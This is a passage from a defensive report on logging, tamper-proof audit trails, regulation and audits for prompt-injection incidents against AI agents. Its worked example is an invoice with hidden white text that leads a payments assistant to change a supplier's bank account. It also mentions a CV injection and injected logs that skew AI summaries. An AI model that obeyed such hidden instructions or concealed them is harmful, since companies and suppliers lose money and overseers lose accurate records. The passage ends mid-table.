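The company can also measure the detector's false alerts itself by running it on a month of normal invoices without blocking any. Nearly all the alerts will be false, and the company can count them to estimate how much work to expect. This trial can't measure recall, because the invoices may include no attacks, or only attacks that the detector misses.

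## What must be logged, and how is the record kept trustworthy?

If the detectors miss the attack in the invoice case, the company can find out what happened only from records its systems made at the time. The accounting system's log shows that the assistant's account changed a bank account number, but not why. To find out why, the company needs a trace, which is the set of linked records of everything the application read, produced and did while handling one request.

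David C advises organisations to base their logging on how an attacker might corrupt the system and what normal operation looks like. The log may need to include the model's full input and output, tool use and calls to other services. Zhang and colleagues list what to monitor at each of the eight stages.

### What to record at each stage

Every record needs the time, a trace ID, and a link to the record that led to it. Without these, an investigator has to guess which events belong together.

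At Stage 1, the application should record who made the request, in which session, and the exact text, because many programs clean up input before storing it, which removes the invisible characters an attacker may have used. Zhang and colleagues compare the raw text with a cleaned version and treat a large difference as a warning sign. They also count tokens per character, because disguised words tend to break into many small tokens.

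At Stages 2 and 3, the client should record the prompt exactly as it sent it, along with the versions of the system prompt and tool list and the model's name and settings. These records show what text and instructions the model received. The order of the passages is also worth keeping, because a model is more likely to follow text near the end of its prompt. If someone edits the system prompt, the log should show who approved the edit.

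For each document retrieved at Stage 3*, the application needs to log the identifier, rank and fingerprint, which help to find suspect documents, along with the source, author and time of the last change. The fingerprint is usually a hash, a short value computed from the document that in practice changes whenever the document does. An investigator can use it to check whether the document has changed since the model read it. A record of the user, the query and the document also shows whether the user had the right to see that document.

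The log must cover both changes to the assistant's memory and the use of that memory in responses. Zhang and colleagues log each change to a memory with its key, its author and a hash of its value, and they tag each response with the memories that the model used. If the assistant saved a false note that a supplier's new account was verified, the change log shows when the note appeared, and the tags show which later answers relied on it.

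At Stage 4, the client should record the model's complete output, including any tool calls the client refuses to run. A tool call's arguments matter more than the tool's name. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a function that normally sends less than $1,000. A request to send far more should trigger a block and an investigation.

Stage 5 needs the most careful records because the application acts there. The client should log the result of each call, the account it ran under, the person it acted for, and the outcome of the permission check. If the call changed something, the log should contain both the old and new values. For an approval, the log should show who gave it, when, and what they saw on screen, since an agent can justify a harmful action with forged facts.

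These records provide several useful signals. One is a low-privilege user triggering a high-privilege tool call, and another is the share of high-impact actions that went ahead without approval. Zhang and colleagues also measure how soon people reverse what the application did, because frequent quick reversals suggest that something is wrong. Tool results can be suspicious too, for instance if a field that should contain only "yes" or "no" contains a sentence.

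At Stages 6 to 8, the application should store the final prompt, the model's response and the text that the user received, which may differ from the response if a filter removed something. It should also store the result of every detector check at any stage: the score, the threshold, the detector's version, the text it examined and what the application did next. The log should include low scores as well as high ones, because if it contains only alerts, nobody can tell later whether the detector missed the attack in the invoice or never checked it.

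### The common format and its gaps

A company can use an existing format instead of inventing its own. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. In its terms, a span is the record of one operation, such as a model call, and a trace links the spans of one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a span for a model call or a tool call should contain.

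By default, the spans leave out most of the evidence described above. They normally include the model and tool names, the token count, and any error. They include the system prompt, messages, tool arguments and tool results only if the developer turns those fields on. OpenTelemetry chose this default because the text is often large and sensitive. In the invoice case, a company using the default settings would know that the assistant had opened a document and edited a supplier, but it would not have the hidden sentences or the new account number.

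Even with every optional field switched on, the record would lack some evidence. OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. It has no field for a document's hash, a trust label or a human approval. A developer could adapt the fields for an evaluation's name, score and explanation to hold a detector's result, but the threshold would need its own field. A company would have to add the missing fields itself and make sure that its tools preserve them.

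The conventions let developers truncate long messages before storing them, which can leave a less obvious gap in the log. If an attacker hides an instruction at the end of a long invoice, the model may process the instruction while the log keeps only the harmless beginning of the invoice.

The format is also still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, marked them as under development, and had not made an official release there by 21 August. An auditor should therefore ask which version a product follows and look at some real spans, because a product that claims compatibility may still leave fields empty.

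### A trace of the invoice attack

The table shows a compact trace of the invoice attack, with invented details. The company stores the full prompt for each of the four model calls separately, and each record links to the one that led to it.

| No. | Time | Stage | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | 1 | Clerk 27 asks the assistant to enter supplier 318's new invoice and prepare the payment |
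| 2 | 09:14:03 | 2–3 | System prompt version 14; tool list version 6; model requested and model that answered |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | 4 | Tool call: open invoice-4471.pdf |
| 4 | 09:14:06 | 5 | Extracted text stored; file hash 9c1e; source: email 88213, outside sender; detector 3.2 gives 0.31, threshold 0.50 |
| 5 | 09:14:09 | 4 | Tool call: change supplier 318's account number to one ending in 9920 |
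| 6 | 09:14:10 | 5 | Run as payments assistant for clerk 27; permission check passed; no approval required; old number ended in 4417; change C-5510 succeeded |
| 7 | 09:14:12 | 4 | Tool call: schedule €12,400 for supplier 318 |
| 8 | 09:14:13 | 5 | Run as payments assistant for clerk 27; payment P-7032 scheduled |
| 9 | 09:14:15 | 6–8 | Reply to clerk: invoice entered, payment ready |

The investigator works backwards from the damage. The accounting system lists C-5510 as the change that replaced the supplier's account number. A search for that reference finds record 6, which links to the tool call in record 5. Record 1 shows that the clerk never asked for a change of bank details.

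The investigator next searches everything the model had read by then for the number ending in 9920. It appears only in the text extracted from the PDF, not in the clerk's request or the system prompt, and is part of an instruction to the assistant to replace the number on file. The investigator opens the file with hash 9c1e and finds the instruction in white text on a white background. Record 4 shows that the detector examined the text but scored it below the threshold, so the company has to improve the detector or its threshold rather than repair a broken connection.

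The investigator can then search all other traces for the same sender, file hash or account number. This may reveal other suppliers whose details the attacker changed, including some whose next payment has not yet gone out. Zhang and colleagues call the result a trace-back report, which reconstructs the order and causes of events.

The trace is strong evidence, but not proof, that the hidden instruction made the model use the number. The model is very unlikely to have produced the right digits by chance, so the number came from the invoice. But other text in the prompt could have led the model to use it.

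### What the company loses with each missing field

Suppose that the company had left one field out of this trace and kept all the others.

| Missing field | What the company could no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Trace number and links | Which of several requests running at the same time caused the change |
| Clerk's exact request | Whether the clerk asked for the new account number |
| Text the model read | Whether the hidden sentences reached the model, since another program might extract the PDF differently |
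| File hash | Whether the PDF now in the folder is the one the assistant opened |
| Source of the document | Who sent it, and which other documents came from the same sender |
| Tool arguments | What the assistant asked for, as distinct from what the accounting system did |
| Result and old value | Whether the change took effect, and which number to restore |
| Account and user | Whether the assistant made the change, and on whose behalf |
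| Approval status | Whether the rules required no approval or someone skipped it |
| Versions of model and prompt | Which configuration to test, and which other requests ran on it |
| Detector score, threshold and version | Whether the detector missed the attack, never ran, or raised an alert that nobody acted on |
| Final reply | Whether the assistant told the clerk about the change |

Some missing records are easier to recover than others. The accounting system may have its own copy of the old account number, and the email server may still have the message. But no other system has the prompt, because the client assembled it for one model call and then discarded it. If the company can store only one large item in full, it should store the prompt.

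### Protecting records from later changes

A log is weak evidence if the people or programs under investigation can edit it. The assistant's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them, because an attacker who controls the assistant could otherwise remove the evidence. It is safest to keep the log in a separate store that has its own administrators and prevents records from being overwritten or deleted until a set date.

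The computers also need synchronised clocks. The trace above combines times from the client, the accounting system and the email server. If the accounting system's clock were ten seconds slow, the bank details would seem to have changed before the assistant opened the invoice, and an investigator might wrongly rule out the invoice as the cause. The links between records preserve the order of events within the trace even when the clocks are wrong, but they don't show when events outside it happened, such as the arrival of the email.

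#### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each record's hash covers the record's own content and the hash of the record before it. If r is a record's content, i its position and ‖ means joining pieces of data together, then:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for this and includes a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. Here is a chain of three records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

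| i | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant opens the invoice | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Assistant asks to change the account number; approval: none | a41f | 7be0 |
| 3 | Accounting system confirms the change | 7be0 | c952 |

Suppose a manager wants to blame the clerk and edits record 2 to read "approval: clerk 27". The checking program recomputes the hash, gets 03d8 instead of 7be0, and reports a mismatch at record 2. If the manager also replaces 7be0 with 03d8, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still contains 7be0 as its previous hash. The manager then has to rewrite record 3, which gives it a new hash, say 51aa.

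The chain is now consistent again, so the company can detect the fraud only if it kept a copy of the original last hash, c952, somewhere the manager can't reach. With that copy, the company could also detect the deletion of record 3, which the chain alone wouldn't show because the two remaining records would still form a valid chain.

Storing such a copy elsewhere is called anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, lets its operator fetch the latest hash and store it externally, for example in a transparency log, which is an append-only list that others can check. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for LLM-controlled robots, either signs the latest hash at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service. An intruder could alter entries made since the last anchor without immediate detection, and with one anchor a day, that could be a whole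 day of payments. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high, which for the payments assistant would include every change to bank details.

Some designs put the anchor on a blockchain. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), trusted timestamping services and transparency logs can offer similar protection, each with its own assumptions about whom to trust. If the company alone runs an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company. That may be enough for an internal investigation, but a supplier or insurer in a dispute over the lost money has reason to ask for an anchor the company doesn't control.

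### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects records from the moment they enter it. It cannot show that a record was true when a program wrote it, that the clock was right, or that the log is complete. If the client never records a tool call, the next record follows the previous one and the chain has no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites work that treats integrity and coverage as separate properties for this reason. It also describes a draft internet standard for agent logs, with hash chains and optional digital signatures. Signatures help establish which program wrote a record, but they can't supply a missing one.

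*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, from the security training company Pistachio, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and used its contents without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. A Pistachio researcher found the fault while testing a product that relied on the log, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft told Pistachio that it did not plan to inform customers, so a company could have protected its copy of the log perfectly without knowing it was incomplete.

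The best check is to compare the traces with the records of a system that keeps its own. If the accounting system lists 212 changes by the assistant's account in a month but the traces contain only 211, the change without a trace is the first to investigate. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between the number of events the client sends and the number the log system receives. Neither comparison would find a document that the assistant read without changing anything, unless the system that stores the document also logs who opens it.

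Missing records need a separate alert because an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The company can have the client send a harmless test record every few minutes and raise an alert if one fails to arrive.

### Why re-running the model may not reproduce the attack

If an investigator repeats the clerk's request, the assistant may not change the account number again, even if the original attack worked exactly as the trace suggests. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different tool calls. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Small rounding differences on the provider's computers can also change a token and everything after it.

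The data and the model can also change after an attack. The supplier's record now contains the attacker's account number, the email may be gone, and the provider may have updated the model. The conventions distinguish the model the client requested from the one that answered, since a general name can point to a newer version from one week to the next. Providers can also change a service without changing its name, so Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints of outside models to detect changes in their behaviour.

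A controlled re-run is still useful. The investigator should disconnect the real accounting system, use the stored prompts and feed the model the recorded tool results, testing both the original invoice and a copy without the white sentences. If the model generates the change request in 14 of 20 runs with the sentences and in none of 20 without them, that is good evidence that the sentences caused it.

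A failed re-run is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If the attack works one time in ten, there is a 12% chance it will fail 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A failed re-run is therefore no reason to discard what the original trace shows.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asks the assistant why it changed the account number, the model generates a new answer from whatever is in its prompt. That answer is not a record of the calculations that produced the tool call. The assistant might reply that the supplier had announced a new bank, which sounds reasonable but repeats the attacker's story. In a new session, the model may not have the original invoice and could still produce a plausible reason.

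The attacker's text can also influence the explanation directly, as in EchoLeak, where the email told Copilot not to mention it. Logs that an AI analyst reads can carry injections in the same way, because outsiders write many of the fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how such injections affected security log summaries written by GPT-4o mini, a small older model. In the worst case, 96% of summaries of malicious entries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of those summaries explicitly called the entry benign, so a check for that word would have caught none of them. Restricting the model to a fixed answer format reduced the figure to 38%.

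These were summaries of other people's actions, not a model's explanations of its own, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a good reason to treat explanations only as leads. If the assistant mentions a notice from the supplier, the investigator can look for that notice in the stored text. The investigator should then base the finding on the notice, the tool call and the links between them.

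### How much text there is to store

Full logging sounds expensive, but for text it often isn't. Suppose that the payments assistant handles 1,000 invoices a day on 250 days a year and makes four model calls for each. An average prompt of 8,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, takes up 32 kilobytes, so the prompts for one invoice need 128 kilobytes. With another 22 kilobytes for outputs and other fields:

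250,000 invoices × 150 kilobytes = 37.5 gigabytes a year

Keeping the original PDFs, at 300 kilobytes each, would add 75 gigabytes. The total of about 113 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary laptop. The company could reduce this total by storing each passage once, because every prompt in a trace repeats most of the previous prompt.

A browser agent that saves 50 one-megabyte screenshots per task would produce 12.5 terabytes over the same number of tasks, more than a hundred times as much data. Searchable log services also usually charge far more per gigabyte than plain file storage. For production systems where volume or sensitive content is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. It has not yet standardized the format of those references, so a company that changes its logging product should check that existing references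 still work.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

A complete log is itself a valuable target. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a travel agent application books a flight correctly, but its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text, where staff who don't need them can read them. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons to keep sensitive content out of a general audit log. Administrators could read private material, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect large amounts of company data from one place.

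Separate storage allows different levels of access. Staff who keep the application running need times, errors and token counts. Security analysts also need tool calls, document sources and detector scores, with private details masked. Only a few investigators should be able to open the full text, and the system should log each time they do. Zhang and colleagues treat repeated viewing of one person's records as a possible sign of insider misuse.

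Redaction, the removal or masking of sensitive values, can destroy evidence. If the company replaced every account number with the word "removed", the investigator could no longer match the number in record 5 to the one in the PDF. The company can instead replace each number with a code that is always the same for that number. A plain hash is not safe, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer can quickly try them all. The company should include a secret key in the hash calculation and keep the key away from the log. Passwords and card security codes have no such use in an investigation, so the application should remove them before it writes the record.

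Zhang and colleagues also monitor redaction coverage, the share of fields marked as sensitive that the system masks. A sudden fall suggests an update has broken the masking. But the measure covers only marked fields, and the text of an invoice or email can contain personal data that nobody has marked. Regular searches of the stored logs for patterns such as card numbers can find some of what the masking missed.

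Removing a record breaks a hash chain, so personal data must be deleted without removing the record that holds it. *aiAuthZ* stores private content in encrypted form and calculates each record's hash from a digest of the content and the decision, not from the encrypted copy. After the retention period, which partly depends on the law, it erases the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, and it still shows that the assistant made the call and what the outcome was. The company should erase content only after checking that no open investigation needs it.

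### Which traces to keep

A company that cannot store everything may keep only a sample of its traces. A sample is enough to measure speed or cost, but a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any particular attack. The company should keep every trace with a high-impact tool call, a detector alert, a refused call or an approval, and sample only the rest.

The log system can't decide at the start of a request whether to keep the trace. The details the conventions supply by then, such as the type of operation, the provider and the model, don't show that the assistant will change a supplier's bank details five seconds later. The system therefore has to hold the whole trace until the request has finished.

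A company that keeps only a sample of its traces may still discard one it later needs. If the assistant reads a forged confirmation in March and only saves a note, that trace looks harmless, even if the note causes damage in April. The company can guard against this by keeping the identifiers, sources, hashes, tool calls and memory changes from every trace, and sampling only the bulky text. In April, an investigator could use these records to trace the note back to the email that prompted it. If the email still exists, its hash would confirm that it is the one the assistant read, and the investigator could read the forged confirmation there.

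## What do laws and standards require?

Laws affect what a company must record and how long it may keep the records. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logging and security, but they cover only systems classified as high-risk, and most don't apply yet. The payments assistant will probably never fall under them. More general laws on personal data, finance and product security already bind the company, but none mentions prompt attacks.

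This is the position in early December 2026:

| Status | Text | Whom or what it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU | Since May 2018 |
| Binding | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies in the EU | Since 17 January 2025 |
| Partly binding | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Incident reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
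| Binding, with unclear effect | AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Binding later | AI Act, Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| Voluntary | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in an organisation | Published in December 2023 |
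| Voluntary | ETSI TS 104 223 and its successor, EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | April 2025 and January 2026 |
| Draft | ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging in AI systems | Final draft in mid-2026 |
| Draft | prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act | Not yet a finished standard |
| Draft | NIST control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Concept paper in August 2025; one outline in January 2026 |
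| Draft | NIST Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity priorities for organisations that use AI | Preliminary draft in December 2025 |

### Which business uses are high-risk

The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The later date, in August 2028, applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems with a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

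Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that an AI system used in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk, because the annex lists particular uses. It lists software that filters job applications, for example, but not a chatbot that tells staff how much holiday they have left. A system with a listed use can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment that the system is exempt before selling it, and authorities can request that document.

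Annex III of the AI Act does not list ordinary invoice processing, so it does not cover the payments assistant, however much money an attacker could divert through it. It does cover recruitment tools, for which the Act will require records that could help to expose a hidden instruction to rate an applicant "extremely qualified", like the one Unit 42 found on a website.

The EU AI Act classifies AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that detects financial fraud. According to William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a credit-scoring system as high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission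 planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definition of an AI system covers agents, with no separate category for them, so an agent is high-risk only if its intended purpose is. The provider sets that purpose, but a company that uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the heavier duties.

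### Who has to do what under the AI Act

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a recruitment tool for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Duty for a high-risk system | Who bears it |
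|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and pass on news of incidents | Deployer |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |

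#### Logging and retention

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its daily operation. It lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which fields to log from the three purposes above.

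How much they must record is open to argument. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* links the first purpose to identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. On that reading, a recruitment tool has to log the text of each CV, because nobody could find a hidden instruction from the applicant's score alone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture. No authority has had to decide the question, since the duty isn't yet in force.

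Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. If a supplier hosts a recruitment tool, the supplier may hold the prompts and the customer only the results, so neither has a complete record. The customer therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the supplier's records after an incident.

Six months may also be too short to trace an attack that works through an assistant's memory.

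#### Cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, though it doesn't mention prompt injection. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

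An instruction hidden in a CV fits that last description well, and so does a forged record. The broader duty would apply too, because an outsider has altered the system's output. It would apply even if the provider objected, as it might, that a model which follows an instruction in its input has worked as designed and made no mistake. It is less clear whether the duty covers direct injection by an employee, since a person with permission to use the system may not count as an unauthorised third party.

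Article 15 requires measures that suit the risk, but it sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. However, detectors' scores vary so much from one collection of texts to another that a buyer could learn very little about resistance to attacks from a single declared figure.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It advises providers to first list everything the agent can do to the outside world, and to enforce limits on the agent's privileges outside the model. Enforcing limits this way is close to David C's advice to constrain an assistant's tools with ordinary code, and a company can do it whether or not its agent is high-risk.

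#### Incident reports

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Many prompt attacks would fall below this threshold. An instruction that moved one applicant up a shortlist might not qualify, but one that leaked thousands of applicants' files probably would, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

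Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after either the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell the provider about the incident immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

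The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Until then, engineers who want to try a new system prompt should work on a copy.

#### What happens before December 2027

The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether any system is legally high-risk yet. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents dates from September 2025, before the postponement, and does not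 resolve this question.

Systems already on the market are treated more leniently. A provider that sells the first unit of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A provider that replaces the underlying language model every few months may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly. An auditor therefore needs the date of the first sale and a list of later changes.

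### Limits on keeping prompts

The AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, and the GDPR limits how long anyone may keep personal data. A prompt from the payments assistant can contain the names of the clerk and the supplier's contact person, and a self-employed supplier's personal bank details. An assistant that reads email may also store messages about illness or religion, which are subject to stricter rules.

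The GDPR does not set a fixed retention period. The company must have a specific purpose for the data, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires them. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, which gives the company a good argument for keeping traces for a while. The chance that prompts might be useful one day does not justify keeping all of them indefinitely.

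The six-month minimum in the AI Act does not override these limits, because Articles 19 and 26 both allow other law, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. The assistant in the invoice case isn't high-risk, so the minimum doesn't apply to it. The company has to justify its own period, for instance based on how long suppliers usually take to notice a missing payment.

A company can delete the full prompts after a few months and keep the hashes, tool calls and sources for longer. Replacing account numbers with keyed codes reduces the risk, but the GDPR still applies to the records while the company has the key. National tax laws usually require companies to keep accounting documents such as invoices for years, so the company will often have to keep the invoice longer than the prompt. If a payment is disputed, the company may keep the relevant traces until the dispute is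 resolved, even if someone named in them asks for erasure.

The GDPR also requires appropriate security for personal data, so companies must protect applications that handle it against prompt attacks. After a leak like EchoLeak, a company would have 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without traces, the company would struggle to identify whose data had leaked. The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR, which were not yet law in mid-2026, according to White & Case.

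### Binding rules in finance and for software makers

DORA applies to a bank's payments assistant whether or not the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act. It requires financial firms to have ways to detect unusual activity, record incidents and report major ones. Firms must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The detailed rules also require firms to protect logs against tampering and to synchronise their clocks. Contracts for technology services that support critical functions must give the firm rights of access and audit, which could help it obtain a model provider's records.

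These rules don't name prompt attacks either, but it is easy to infer that they apply. DORA defines incidents by their effect on systems, data and services, so the wording of the attack doesn't matter. If a hidden sentence causes an AI application to change a customer's bank details, it damages the integrity of the bank's data just as malware would.

The AI Act avoids some duplication for financial institutions. They keep the logs of high-risk systems with the documentation that financial law already requires, and they meet the duty to monitor how those systems operate by following that law's governance rules. Under Article 73, providers with equivalent reporting duties in other EU law have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

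In the United States, New York's cybersecurity regulation requires financial firms to maintain audit trails that help detect and respond to attacks, and to keep those audit trails for at least three years. Firms must keep records that can reconstruct material transactions for at least five years. Both periods are much longer than the AI Act's minimum.

Outside finance, a company's duties depend on what it does. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists prompt injection among the threats to agents and describes several EU and UK laws that can apply to the same agent. These include NIS2, a directive on the security of important services such as energy and health, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software makers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly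 enough to include a weakness to prompt injection. But if every LLM has that weakness, makers and authorities still have to agree on which successful attacks reveal a reportable flaw.

A high-risk AI system that meets the essential security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

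### Standards for logging and AI security

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logs. It describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in event records, for use alongside a company's risk management. It had reached its final draft by mid-2026. A company can use the draft to plan its logs, but should record which version it used.

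The European draft prEN 18229-1 matters more for the AI Act than ISO/IEC 24970 does. If the EU cites a finished European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A draft doesn't create this presumption, and publishing ISO/IEC 24970 wouldn't automatically create it either.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a finished standard for managing AI across an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. Its controls include event logs, at least while a system is in use, but the company decides which controls apply and justifies any it leaves out. The certificate covers the management system rather than the security of a particular application, so a certified company could still have a payments assistant that follows instructions hidden in white text.

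ETSI, a European standards organisation, addresses prompt attacks more directly. Its TS 104 223 grew out of a British government code of practice that named indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own security rules. The specification's 13 principles cover a system from design to the end of its life. Operators must log system and user actions to support investigations, and should analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. These requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or agree to it in a contract. EN 304 223, a full European Standard, has replaced the specification, but its new status does not make it compulsory or give it the legal effect of a standard cited under the AI Act.

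### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for most US federal systems and voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires it. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The overlays still cover ordinary assistants and prediction tools. NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so readers will see both names.

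NIST plans overlays for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. It has issued a concept paper for the whole project and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive systems, which classify or forecast. Assistants and agents are the types most exposed to prompt attacks, but NIST has listed no draft for them beyond the concept paper. The overlays will draw on NIST's attack taxonomy, which names direct and indirect prompt injection.

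The Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A company could use the profile to decide that monitoring its payments assistant is a priority, then use an overlay to choose the controls. NIST issued the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop in January 2026.

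Until the agent overlays exist, an organisation can use the audit controls already in SP 800-53. These call for records of what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. They also cover protecting the records and keeping them for a set period. The records need not include the model's full input, so the organisation would have to add that requirement itself.

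## How should an audit test the defences?

An audit tests whether a company's controls work. A control is a safeguard that the company says it operates and that somebody else can check.

Suppose that after the fraud, the company in the invoice case requires an employee to ring the supplier on a number already on file before any change to the supplier's bank details takes effect. An auditor needs to know whether this control is well designed, meaning that it would stop the attack if everyone followed it, and whether it operated, meaning that somebody made the call every time. A well-designed control can still fail to operate. Bankr, for example, had a sensible block on commands from Grok, but it was missing from the version that the attacker stole from.

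A record of past operation is better evidence for some controls than for others. An employee who phones to verify invoices makes the same call whether an invoice is honest or false, so a year of completed calls is good evidence that the next one will be made. But a detector may scan documents for a year without any of them containing an attack, and its clean record then doesn't show what it would catch. The auditor has to test controls like this by supplying attacks.

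### What existing audits cover

ISACA's *Audit and Assurance Guidance for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* notes that AI auditing has no single standard method. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, points its readers to a library of AI controls instead. In practice, a company combines several existing kinds of audit:

| Form | Question it answers | Who does it | Usual evidence | What it can miss |
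|---|---|---|---|---|
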